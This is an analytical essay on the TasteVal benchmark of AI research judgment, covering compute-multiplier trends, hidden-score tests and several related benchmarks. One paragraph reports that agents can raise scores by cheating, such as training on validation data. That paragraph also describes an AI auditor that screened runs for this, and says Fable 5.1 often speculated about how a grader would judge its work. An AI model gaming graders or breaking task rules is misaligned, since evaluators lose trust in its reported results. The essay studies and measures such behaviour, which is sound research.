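Future scores could test the trend's predictions. The later line, extended beyond the data, gives a multiplier of about 2.6 for a model released on the same day as Fable 5.2, and a little over 3 for one released in early December 2026. Starting from Opus 5.5's own score instead would give about 4 in December. The line is probably more reliable, since the highest score in a group is usually partly due to luck.

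GPT-5.4 scored 45% below the trend line and GPT-5.2 scored about 40% above it, the largest deviations in each direction. A December model could therefore score from about 1.8 to 4.5 without contradicting the trend. That range is too wide for one new score to show whether the fast growth has continued. If growth had returned to one doubling every 14 months after Opus 5.5, the best models would now have a multiplier of about 2.6, which is well within that range.

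The two possibilities should be easier to tell apart by March 2027, for which the fast trend predicts a multiplier of about 6.5 and the slow trend about 3. If the fast trend holds, Jaffe and Sherburn will soon need a stronger reference than Opus 5.0.

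## Why final scores show no acceleration

Only the compute multiplier has doubled every three months. In the same runs, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the performance multiplier, a model's final score relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8 months). From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose about fivefold, from 0.22 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold.

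Opus 5.5 ends only 14% above the expert baseline, although its compute multiplier is 2.30. Both figures can be right if an expert's score rises quickly at first and then slowly, because a small improvement late in the run would take many hours of computing.

### How steady the scores are

Jaffe and Sherburn ran the same scan for a trend break on the final scores. The F statistic again peaked on 11 December 2025, but at 7.2 instead of 26.5. About 12% of the artificial data sets with no change in trend had a peak at least that high (p = 0.12), so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend line, which accounts for 83% of the variation in the logarithms of the scores.

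A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that growth was steady. Lines fitted separately to the published scores before and after the break have doubling times of about 28 and 11 months. Seventeen models with scores this noisy are too few to confirm or rule out such a speed-up. But even 11 months is far longer than three months, so the gap between the two measures needs another explanation.

### An illustrative expert curve

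Suppose an expert's score after C GPU hours is

s = ln(1 + C) ÷ ln 41

where ln is the natural logarithm. The score is 0 at the start and 1 after 40 hours. This curve is an illustration, not a finding, and it does not come from the TasteVal experts' results. On it, the expert reaches half the final score after 5.4 hours and 82% after 20 hours, then spends the other 20 hours on the last 18%. Another 40 hours would bring the score only to 1.18.

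Logarithmic progress occurs in practice. When METR (2026) ran AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun contest, the newer agents' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of the money spent.

Now take a model that finishes its 40 hours with a score of s. The expert needed 41^s − 1 hours to get that far, so

compute multiplier = (41^s − 1) ÷ 40

Final scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give multipliers of about 0.04, 0.14, 0.31 and 0.68. From 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises by less than a third, but the multiplier more than doubles.

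The table compares this curve with five models that Jaffe and Sherburn measured directly against the experts.

| Model | Performance multiplier | Compute multiplier on the illustrative curve | Measured compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

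If the experts had improved at a constant rate for all 40 hours, GPT-5.2's compute multiplier would be about 0.70 instead of 0.28. So the experts' curves probably flatten, though many other flattening curves would fit these five models about as well as the logarithm.

Opus 4.5 fits badly, because it has the same compute multiplier as GPT-5 but a much lower final score. This may be partly because of how Jaffe and Sherburn average the scores. If none of a model's runs beats the naive solution on a task, they score that task as 0.01. A model that scores 0.6 on seven tasks and 0.01 on the eighth gets a performance multiplier of only 0.36. The compute multiplier falls less, because the expert's first solution sets a minimum for it.

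Applying the formula to a model that beats the expert also requires assuming that the model climbs the same curve as the expert, but faster. Opus 5.5's final score of 1.14 then corresponds to a compute multiplier of 1.7. The measured multiplier of 2.30 is higher, but its interval easily includes 1.7.

### From steady scores to a shorter doubling time

Suppose that final scores double every 14.6 months without any change of pace. On the illustrative curve, the doubling time of the compute multiplier, in months, is then

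D = 14.6 × (1 − 41^(−s)) ÷ (s × ln 41)

For very low scores, D is close to 14.6 months. It falls to 9.5 months at a score of 0.25, 6.6 at 0.5, 5.2 at 0.7 and 3.8 at expert level. The compute multiplier accelerates even though the growth in scores has not changed.

Each doubling of compute adds about the same amount to the expert's score, roughly 0.18 after the first few hours. A score that grows exponentially rises by larger and larger amounts. For example, it might go from 0.25 to 0.5 in one 14.6-month period and from 0.5 to 1 in the next. The larger rise corresponds to more doublings of compute, so the compute multiplier doubles faster over time. If scores instead rose by the same amount each month, the multiplier would double at a nearly constant rate.

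The illustration reproduces only part of the measured acceleration. The single line through the scores passes through about 0.16 in June 2023, 0.65 in December 2025 and 1.0 in September 2026. On the curve, those scores correspond to compute multipliers of 0.02, 0.26 and 1.0. The multiplier therefore doubles about every eight months in the first period and every four and a half months in the second, compared with measured doubling times of 14.0 and 3.0 months.

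A modest speed-up in the scores could account for the rest. With the two separate score lines, which double every 28 and 11 months, the same curve gives doubling times of about 17 and 3.3 months for the compute multiplier. A three-month doubling time is therefore a plausible result of a flattening expert curve combined with a speed-up in scores too small for the trend-break test to confirm. A different curve would change the share attributed to each.

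### What the illustration leaves out

A scoring rule could also make the compute multiplier rise faster around the expert's level. Jaffe and Sherburn count the weaker run's whole 40 hours, even if its last improvement came much earlier. Suppose an expert and a model both make their last improvement at hour 20. If the model ends just below the expert, its multiplier is about 20/40, or 0.5. If it ends just above, the expert's run is the weaker one, and the multiplier is 40/20, or 2, which is four times as high.

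The rule is defensible because the weaker run had 40 hours and never got further. But as more of a model's runs overtake the expert, the average multiplier gets an extra increase that the smooth curve doesn't include. Even the newest models stall early often enough for this to matter.

Reference chaining also means that a single expert curve can't describe all of the comparisons. The multipliers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o depend partly on how GPT-4's own score rises during a run, and those of the five newest models in the fit depend partly on how Opus 5.0's score rises. Chaining doesn't cause the acceleration, though, since direct comparisons with the experts give about the same doubling time.

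Shorter runs provide a partial check on the illustration. After a few hours, the expert's score is still rising steeply, so weaker models should be further behind. On the illustrative curve, a model with a compute multiplier of 0.1 reaches 43% of the expert's score after 40 hours but only 23% after five. Scores measured at five hours should therefore grow faster as models catch up. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs short, the doubling time of the performance multiplier fell from 14.6 months at 40 hours to 11.6 at ten hours and 10.5 at five. This evidence is weak because both shorter-run estimates lie well inside the interval around the 40-hour estimate.

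The experts' real score curves on each task would be a much better test. Jaffe and Sherburn plot the best human attempt on four tasks and a combined curve for all eight. With the data behind every task's curve, anyone could recalculate the compute multiplier using the experts' actual scores instead of the logarithm. If steady score gains produced little or no acceleration in the multiplier, the flattening curve would be the wrong explanation.

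### Why savings in computing may matter more

The acceleration in the compute multiplier is real even if the illustration is right. Models have needed less and less chip time to reach a given result, and that time has fallen faster since December 2025. The illustration only shows that this could happen without a sudden change in the models.

The value of that saving depends on how a laboratory uses it. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 matches the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. A laboratory with a long list of similar problems could then move on to the next one, where progress is still fast, and have two expert-level results within the same 40 hours. A laboratory that has to focus on one crucial problem would keep going and end up with a result perhaps 14% better. The compute multiplier is the better guide in the first case and the performance multiplier in the second.

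Real research can have diminishing returns too. An earlier analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun by METR (2026) covers 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. The first 20 were mostly known techniques that contestants copied or adapted, and only one was a new invention, compared with a third of the later records. In its study of agents on the same contest, METR estimated that a 1% improvement cost about $200 in labour early on and about $2,500 later. When progress gets this much more expensive, a method that needs half the resources is valuable even if the next improvement is small.

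After that rise, however, the cost of a 1% improvement stayed about level while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. Returns still diminished in seconds, because a 1% improvement saves 1.8 seconds when training takes three minutes but only 0.9 seconds when it takes one and a half.

TasteVal's final scores depend on the choice of unit in the same way. In the nine-language example, a model with an error of 4.5, halfway between the naive solution's 5.0 and the expert's 4.0, had a performance multiplier of 0.5. Many researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the error, and on that scale the same model gets 0.62. The compute multiplier would be the same on both scales, because it depends only on when each run reached a given result. This is a good reason to prefer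 the compute multiplier, and to be careful with the exact figure of 14.6 months.

When the curve of score against compute is flat, a small error in score becomes a large error in estimated compute. Opus 5.5's performance multiplier has an interval of 1.01 to 1.31, but the top of the interval for its compute multiplier is nearly four times the bottom. METR had the same problem with its expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than an agent. Raising the assumed human cost of a 1% improvement from $2,500 to $10,000 moved Opus 4.8's horizon from $3,300 to $14,400, even though the improvement at which the two cost curves cross rose only from about 1.3% to 1.4%.

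## What the gains consist of, and whether they are research taste

On the day TasteVal came out, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that it tests how well a model optimises a metric, not whether the model has taste. David Pfau, a machine-learning researcher, rejected the benchmark's definition of taste. Neil Chowdhury, who had worked on MLE-bench with Jaffe and Sherburn, took the opposite view and thought the plot of compute multipliers was important.

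The objection fits how the tasks work. The validation score predicts the hidden test score well, because both use the same kind of data. In the nine-language task, a Researcher could raise the share of Zulu, keep the change if the error fell, and then do the same with Basque. Someone could follow that routine for 40 hours without any idea of what makes good training text. Researchers at a leading laboratory often have no such score. They have to decide what would count as progress, and a bad decision can waste months of their work.

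Blind trial and error does badly on the compute multiplier because failed trials also use GPU hours. Suppose each trial takes an hour and one change in ten helps. A Researcher who picks changes at random finds about four improvements in 40 hours, while one whose guesses are right half the time finds about 20. Most researchers would call the ability to guess that well at least part of taste, so the dispute is partly about what "taste" means.

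The term "research taste" affects how other people describe the result. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, call it a doubling of AI's "ability to self-direct research". A TasteVal Researcher doesn't direct itself in that sense, because someone else supplies the problem and the measure of success. In Hall and Myers's own test, on political economy, the newest models designed studies well but mostly failed to pick better questions.

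An agent can also raise its score by cheating. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI agent audit every run for scores that broke the task's rules, for example by training on the validation data. They checked the flagged cases by hand and threw out the ones they confirmed. Among the official submissions, which are the solutions that Researchers chose to put forward, the auditor flagged none from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at maximum effort. Jaffe and Sherburn also reviewed 16 Fable 5.1 runs for speculation about how a grader would treat the work. They found it in about half, but the model tended to take the stricter reading of the rules when in doubt.

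### Hiding the score

Removing the metric tests the objection more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their tasks so that the Researcher had no validation data, no validation scores and no scoring function. The new descriptions mention a held-out score without explaining how it works, but they give enough hints that success isn't a matter of luck. Two models attempted each of these tasks six times. The table gives their compute multipliers on the same four tasks with and without the score, with 95% intervals in brackets.

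| Model | Score visible | Score hidden | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06–0.28) | 0.057 (0.021–0.16) | 40% (13–110%) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64–1.85) | 0.54 (0.23–1.34) | 49% (19–104%) |

Both models lost about half of their multiplier or a little more when the score was hidden. Opus 5.0 is 8 times as efficient as Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about 9.5 times as efficient with it hidden. The models came out eight months apart, so these ratios correspond to one doubling every 2.7 months and every 2.5 months, respectively. If newer models had only become better at following a visible score, Opus 5.0's lead should have shrunk when the score was hidden.

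However, four tasks are weak evidence. Both intervals for the share retained include 100%, so the drop could be chance. If we treat the two intervals as independent, a rough calculation puts the hidden-score gap between the models between about 2.4-fold and 37-fold. This implies a doubling time of one and a half to six months, before allowing for uncertainty in the visible-score gap. The comparison also covers only two models, both from Anthropic.

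The hidden-score levels are lower bounds on how the models compare with people, because the experts who set the baseline could see their scores. If hiding the score had also halved the experts' efficiency, Opus 5.0 would still roughly match them.

The models' behaviour in these runs is more direct evidence about the objection than the multipliers are. Both models built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, and scores on that part often predicted the test score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data.

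In the published nine-language task, for example, which was not one of the four, the training pool is raw web text full of menus, cookie notices and spam, but the test text is filtered and clean. A Researcher who evaluated language models on a slice of the pool would reward them for predicting cookie notices. Choosing a better evaluation requires judgment about what to measure, which metric optimisation leaves out. Even so, the Researcher in these variants knows that a score exists and that someone has already decided the problem is worth solving.

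### Known methods in new combinations

Metric optimisation could also mean that models only adjust settings until the score improves. To see what the models actually did, Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 official submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned:** the submission follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings.
- **Composed:** it combines published components that nobody had put together in that way, using each more or less as published.
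- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- **Invented:** at least one structural component doesn't exist in the literature.

In the nine-language task, a Tuned submission might consist of an ordinary balanced selection tested at several learning rates. A Composed one might combine a published quality filter with a published rule for dividing the token budget between languages.

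The sample has 30 submissions from each of 18 models, drawn equally from each model's worst, middling and best runs. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are missing because they almost never chose an official submission. Anthropic's Fable 5.0 labelled each submission, with web access and up to 100 turns to search the literature.

It labelled none of the 540 as Invented. A further search through about 1,600 experiments from the top tenth of runs, including failed and rejected ones, also found nothing Invented. Tuned submissions are the majority in runs with a multiplier below 0.5, and Composed ones are the majority in every group above that, so the better runs did more than adjust settings. Models older than GPT-5.6 Sol each have at most one Modified submission in 30.

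The human experts' official submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, and none were Invented, so matching an expert on these tasks means combining published methods well. There were only 24 human runs, so the Modified share is about two submissions. If experts invented something in one run out of ten, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no inventions in 24 runs.

The labels also depend on how strict the labeller is. A patient search can find a precedent for almost any idea, so "none Invented" might partly reflect a strict standard, although the same standard applied to the experts.

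Forty GPU hours may also be too few for inventing new techniques to be worthwhile on an unfamiliar problem. The early records in the NanoGPT speedrun, too, came mostly from known techniques, which are easy to try and likely to work. A TasteVal run probably ends with many known techniques still untried. If so, the benchmark provides little evidence of how models would do once those techniques ran out.

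Jaffe and Sherburn similarly suggest that growth could slow if further progress needs new ideas. They attribute most of the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning that models have become better at tuning settings and at fairly difficult adaptations of known methods. Modified submissions have recently appeared, which is a small sign that models are moving beyond recombination, but going from there to invention may be much harder.

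### Habits in which the experts were better

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models handled evidence less carefully than the best people did. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

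Skipping that check can mislead a Researcher badly. Suppose identical runs typically differ by 0.02 in score, and a Researcher tries 20 useless changes once each. The highest-scoring of the 20 will look almost 0.04 better than the rest by chance. A Researcher who doesn't know the size of the noise will adopt it, and may spend the next several experiments building on it.

Fable 5.1 also packed several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The best human attempts averaged about 49 proposed experiments and 5.4 cancellations, compared with 24 and 0.6 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 seldom abandoned an idea and usually cancelled an experiment only because of a bug. The experts were more willing to stop an experiment that looked unpromising and save the remaining GPU time.

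The monitor rejected 5.6 of the experts' descriptions per run, mostly for being too vague, compared with 0.3 for Fable 5.1. Rejections became much rarer as the experts learned the system.

Fable 5.1 has a higher multiplier than the best experts despite its careless habits, although its interval leaves some doubt. Its other strengths evidently made up for the carelessness. Carelessness may also do unusually little harm on TasteVal, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise. The same habits would do more harm in research where results are hard to tell from chance.

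### Predicting what an experiment will show

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill separately on four tasks, using 1,173 experiments that models and people had proposed in 120 of the main runs. The model being tested read the task, the description of the experiment, and the run's earlier experiments with their scores, then predicted the next validation score.

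The scaled error is the prediction error divided by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the same run. If scores had been changing by 0.10 per step and the prediction is off by 0.04, the scaled error is 0.4. Using the last score as the prediction gives an average scaled error of 0.608.

No predictor could reach zero error, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Based on 24 experiments re-run nine times each with new seeds, even a predictor that knew each experiment's true average result would have a scaled error of about 0.211. The true minimum is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

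Models have now closed half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and this floor, which puts their error at about 0.41. That error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model. If the fitted curve continues, models will close 90% of the gap in October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

This is far slower than the growth of the compute multiplier, and it is evidence against every part of experimental judgment doubling every three months. Both rates can still be right, because a Researcher has to choose the better experiment, which doesn't require an accurate forecast of its score. For example, a model might expect two changes to improve the score by 0.03 and 0.01 when the true gains are 0.10 and 0.02. Both forecasts are poor, but the model would still choose the better change. A Researcher also has to think of good candidates,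 whereas the prediction test supplies them.

### How much is extra thinking

Part of the trend might come from longer reasoning, because newer models can usually reason for longer and the compute multiplier doesn't include the cost of that reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the effect by running Opus 5.0 with different amounts of thinking.

| Opus 5.0 setting | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
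|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Medium effort | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Maximum effort | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Maximum effort, forced to think between experiments | 2.11 | 1.29 |

In the last setting, the model must keep working while an experiment runs, until it has written 200,000 tokens or the experiment has finished. On the six tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn used to compare the settings, this produced a 38% gain over ordinary maximum effort, with an interval from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. The table suggests a larger gain of 64%. At the recent pace, a 38% gain is worth about 1.4 months of progress. The setting raised the total cost of a run by 53%.

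The extra thinking often led the model to write down numerical predictions before seeing a result, list the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and read more widely in the literature. The model cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 at ordinary maximum effort. It could therefore adopt some of the experts' good habits, though it didn't show them by default.

Opus 5.0's multiplier is 2.2 times as high at maximum effort as at low effort. That is a little more than one doubling, or about three and a half months of growth at the trend rate. An increase in thinking could therefore explain a noticeable share of the three doublings between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5. Even if it explained as much growth as the whole step from low to maximum effort, the remaining growth would be about one doubling every five months, still much faster than the earlier period's one every 14 months.

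The actual contribution is probably smaller. Nearly all the reasoning models ran at their highest available setting, so the trend includes any rise in that maximum. But every Anthropic model in the fit from Opus 4.6 onwards ran at maximum effort, and their multipliers still doubled about every three months.

"Maximum" may allow more thinking in a newer model, so it is useful to compare costs. Based on the reported cost ratios, a run with Opus 5.5 costs about 8% more than one with Opus 5.0, and its multiplier is 1.8 times as high. Fees for all the AI agents in a run were $190 with Opus 4.8 and, after subtracting chip time, about $180 with Opus 5.5, whose multiplier is 2.7 times as high. Prices per token can differ between models, and the fees include the Coder's work. Even so, heavier spending does not easily explain the growth since May 2026.

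GPT-5.2, the model at the trend break, was the only model not run at its top setting; it ran at "high". A better score for GPT-5.2 would make the later trend line start higher and climb less steeply. Refitting the published multipliers with its score raised by 50% lengthens the doubling time from 3.0 to about 3.3 months.

Whether thinking should count as taste depends on which resources are scarce. When a person thinks for a week and then picks the right experiment, we credit their judgment without counting the week against them. But a model's thinking runs on chips that a laboratory could use for experiments. The multiplier leaves out the fees for the AI agents, which make up nearly two thirds of the total cost of an average Opus 5.5 run. In an experiment that occupies thousands of chips, thinking would be a much smaller share of the cost, so leaving it out would matter less.

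### What the cost difference could buy

The average expert attempt costs about as much as 32 attempts by Opus 5.5. Most of the human cost is salary, which Jaffe and Sherburn put at $119 an hour. The median person worked for 67 hours.

They count this difference as a reason to think the multiplier understates what models can do. A laboratory could spend the savings on better results. But running the model 32 times and keeping the best result would take up to 1,280 GPU hours instead of 40, which would not help if chips are the bottleneck. The laboratory would then have to spend the money on things that use no experiment time, such as longer thinking. The one measured step in that direction brought an uncertain 38% gain and raised total cost by about half.

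The model's cost also depends on the set-up. In preliminary tests, a small change to the software around the Researcher, which let it reuse text it had already processed, cut its fees about fivefold without affecting its performance. The cost ratio of 32 is for one set-up at 2026 prices.

### Biases in the level and in the rate

Jaffe and Sherburn list several ways their results could mislead, divided into biases in the multiplier's level and biases in its growth.

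The tasks are probably too tidy. METR has a checklist of 16 features that make a task messy, such as unclear feedback or the need for real-time coordination. Jaffe and Sherburn score their own tasks at 7.5 on average, compared with about 3.7 for the tasks in METR's first time-horizon study. But they acknowledge that the features their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

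However, they made little effort to get the best performance out of the models. A newer Coder or better software around the Researcher might raise the scores.

In the experiments, hiding the score cut the multipliers by half or slightly more, while forced thinking raised one by about 38%. If Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 also fell by half, it would be 1.15, barely above that of experts who could see their scores. So the claim that models have overtaken people depends heavily on how tidy the problem is and on how much the experts' multiplier would fall in the same conditions.

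A bias affects the growth rate only if it changes over time. Slower progress at choosing problems could be one such bias. Reliance on known methods could be another, though it matters more for future growth than for past growth. Models did become more efficient at combining published techniques, but each problem has a limited number of untried combinations.

The measured growth rate could also be too low. Jaffe and Sherburn expect faster growth with parallel experiments. They also note that developers may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments well, in which case the gains so far are a by-product of general progress.

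Direct training could speed up the trend, but it would also make the metric-optimisation objection harder to answer. Problems with quick, clear scores are the easiest to train on. A model that has practised on thousands of them could do much better on TasteVal without choosing better experiments in research where nobody supplies a score. The hidden-score variants would help detect this, because such a model should lose more of its multiplier than Opus 5.0 did when the score is hidden. But four tasks would be too few to measure that loss with any confidence.

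## Other tests of AI research judgment

TasteVal leaves out parts of research taste such as the choice of a problem, which nobody can score within minutes. To test these parts, researchers have tried using expert opinion, later publications, a leading scholar's papers and the results of whole research projects as the standard for the right answer. Models still do clearly worse than people on most of these tests.

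### Choosing between proposals as experts would

TASTE, which Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model reads both proposals in a pair and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, was right 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would be right 77% of the time.

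Opus 4.6 read 93 project proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic and worked out questions that might have prompted them. It then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each one. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart.

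Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77% by comparing that researcher's preference with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5.0's 60% is at the edge of what luck would usually produce. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one reached 60%. The effect of extra thinking is better evidence that Fable 5.0 has some ability. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. None of the other four models in that comparison improved in both versions.

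Some of the models' errors came from misreading the task. The models dwelt on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to, mostly when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5.0 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

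In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran TASTE with newer models. They scored near chance (50%), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A below-chance score could be bad luck or the result of a consistent preference that runs against the researchers', such as one for proposals that answer the question most directly.

### How far to trust the experts' labels

Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For proposals that answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found agreement clearly above chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. There were 65 such comparisons out of 353, and the researchers agreed on 68% of them.

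A simple model shows how much disagreement of this kind limits a test. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% gives a p of about 0.62. A perfect judge of research would therefore match only 62% of the unfiltered labels, and a test based on them could hardly distinguish that judge from one who guesses. The final benchmark's agreement of 77% gives a p of about 0.87, which is high enough to distinguish good judges from bad ones, but only on pairs where a researcher saw a clear difference.

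Correcting for label noise with the same model makes Fable 5.0 look worse relative to people, so noise doesn't explain the gap between them. Fable 5.0 matches 60% of the labels. If the labels are right 87% of the time, it would pick the better proposal in about 64% of pairs, compared with 87% for a typical researcher.

Shared bias might explain the researchers' agreement. All ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and people who work together can agree because they follow the same fashions. They also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The benchmark compares these researchers, who could catch misreadings in discussion, with models working alone.

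A more serious problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers' preferences are untested forecasts. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experts at first rated models' ideas above people's, but much of that advantage disappeared once researchers tried the ideas. If experts can misjudge ideas that badly, a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

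### What researchers went on to cite and publish

A test of research judgment can use later events as its standard instead of opinion. In December 2025, *TastyBench*, by Mahajan and colleagues, ranked 38 papers on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The ranking was by citation velocity, the slope of a straight line fitted to each paper's citations over its first 15 months. A model then read descriptions of the papers in pairs, with the results left out, and chose the better project to pursue. Its choices produced a second ranking to compare with the first.

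Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking poorly, even when told that citations were the only goal. Giving the judging model longer summaries helped little. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one.

Mahajan and colleagues had no human baseline, so the test can't show that people would have done better. Citations also depend on how famous the authors are and how much computing power they had. Every paper in the set described an idea that had worked well enough to be published, so the test leaves out a large part of taste, which is recognising ideas that won't work.

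*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) compares models with whole research communities. Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that people in those fields published between January and August 2026. A separate model summarised each proposal and paper by its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and checked whether similar documents matched on each point.

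Two papers by different people rarely match on everything, so Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another and called the result the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The table gives the share of 2026 papers on automated research that had a match on each point. The agents in the table had each been assigned a topic.

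| Compared with the 2026 papers | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 19.1% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 5.3% | 14.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.4% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Approaches and plans are more specific than problems, so they match less often for people too. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also falls further behind people, with a match rate that drops from about a sixth of the human rate on problems to a thirtieth on plans.

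One of the published cases concerns language models too large to fit in fast memory. Such a model has many parts, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each word. Fetching experts from slow memory takes time, so researchers retrained the router in a 2026 paper to favour recently used experts. In one proposal for the same problem, Qwen3.8-27B suggested predicting which experts would be needed next, without changing the language model. In another, it suggested retraining the router, which shows that Qwen3.8-27B could reach the human approach, though agents seldom did.

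Writing more proposals barely helped. Zhong and colleagues enlarged some groups from 300 proposals to the number of papers in the field, up to 17 times more, but the matches levelled off well below the human level. Their agents' ideas also resembled one another more than the papers did. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise reports that models' ideas cover a much narrower range of problems and kinds of contribution than people's.

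A proposal that matches no paper could still be a good idea that nobody has had yet. To check, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 192 documents, half proposals and half papers, without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, proposals averaged 39 overall and papers 49. The gap was largest for expected success, where proposals averaged 50 and papers 71. Proposals with no matching paper averaged 47 on expected success, compared with 54 for those with a match. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than missed opportunities.

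The data don't fully support that conclusion. The two groups of proposals differ by barely one point in overall rating (38 and 39). The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings, although they guessed the same of 39% of the papers. The papers describe ideas that had already been tried, which gives them an advantage when reviewers rate expected success.

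*IdeaTaste* measures whether models would do what a research community did. This is an odd measure of taste, because a field led by researchers with excellent taste might have done something else. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but got the lowest ratings from reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, and almost as high as the papers overall.

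### A political economist's papers

SnyderBench, from November 2026, compares research proposals by AI models with the work of James Snyder, a leading political economist. Hall and Myers created the test, and Snyder was Hall's doctoral adviser. Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic received summaries of 22 Snyder papers as examples of good taste, and each wrote up to 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which.

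The graders judged the research question and the design separately. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. From January 2026, almost every new frontier model beat Snyder on design. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident affects otherwise similar places differently.

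Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and the standards for such designs have risen since. A model can beat an old paper by applying methods that a good student would learn today, which takes less skill than writing the paper did at the time.

The graders still mostly preferred Snyder's questions. But Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better, so this part of the test has the same weakness as TASTE's unfiltered labels. They suggest that a good question in political science may be what the economist Alex Imas calls a relational good, something people value because a person made it. If so, graders who know that a model wrote a question might always rate it lower. The simpler possibility is that experts disagree about what matters in politics, so no model could satisfy them all.

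### Whole research projects

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October 2026, comes closest to testing whether a model can do the research that improves AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's basic training on text. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours, 75 times TasteVal's limit, and no internet access.

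On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing baseline. But the method slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5.0 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

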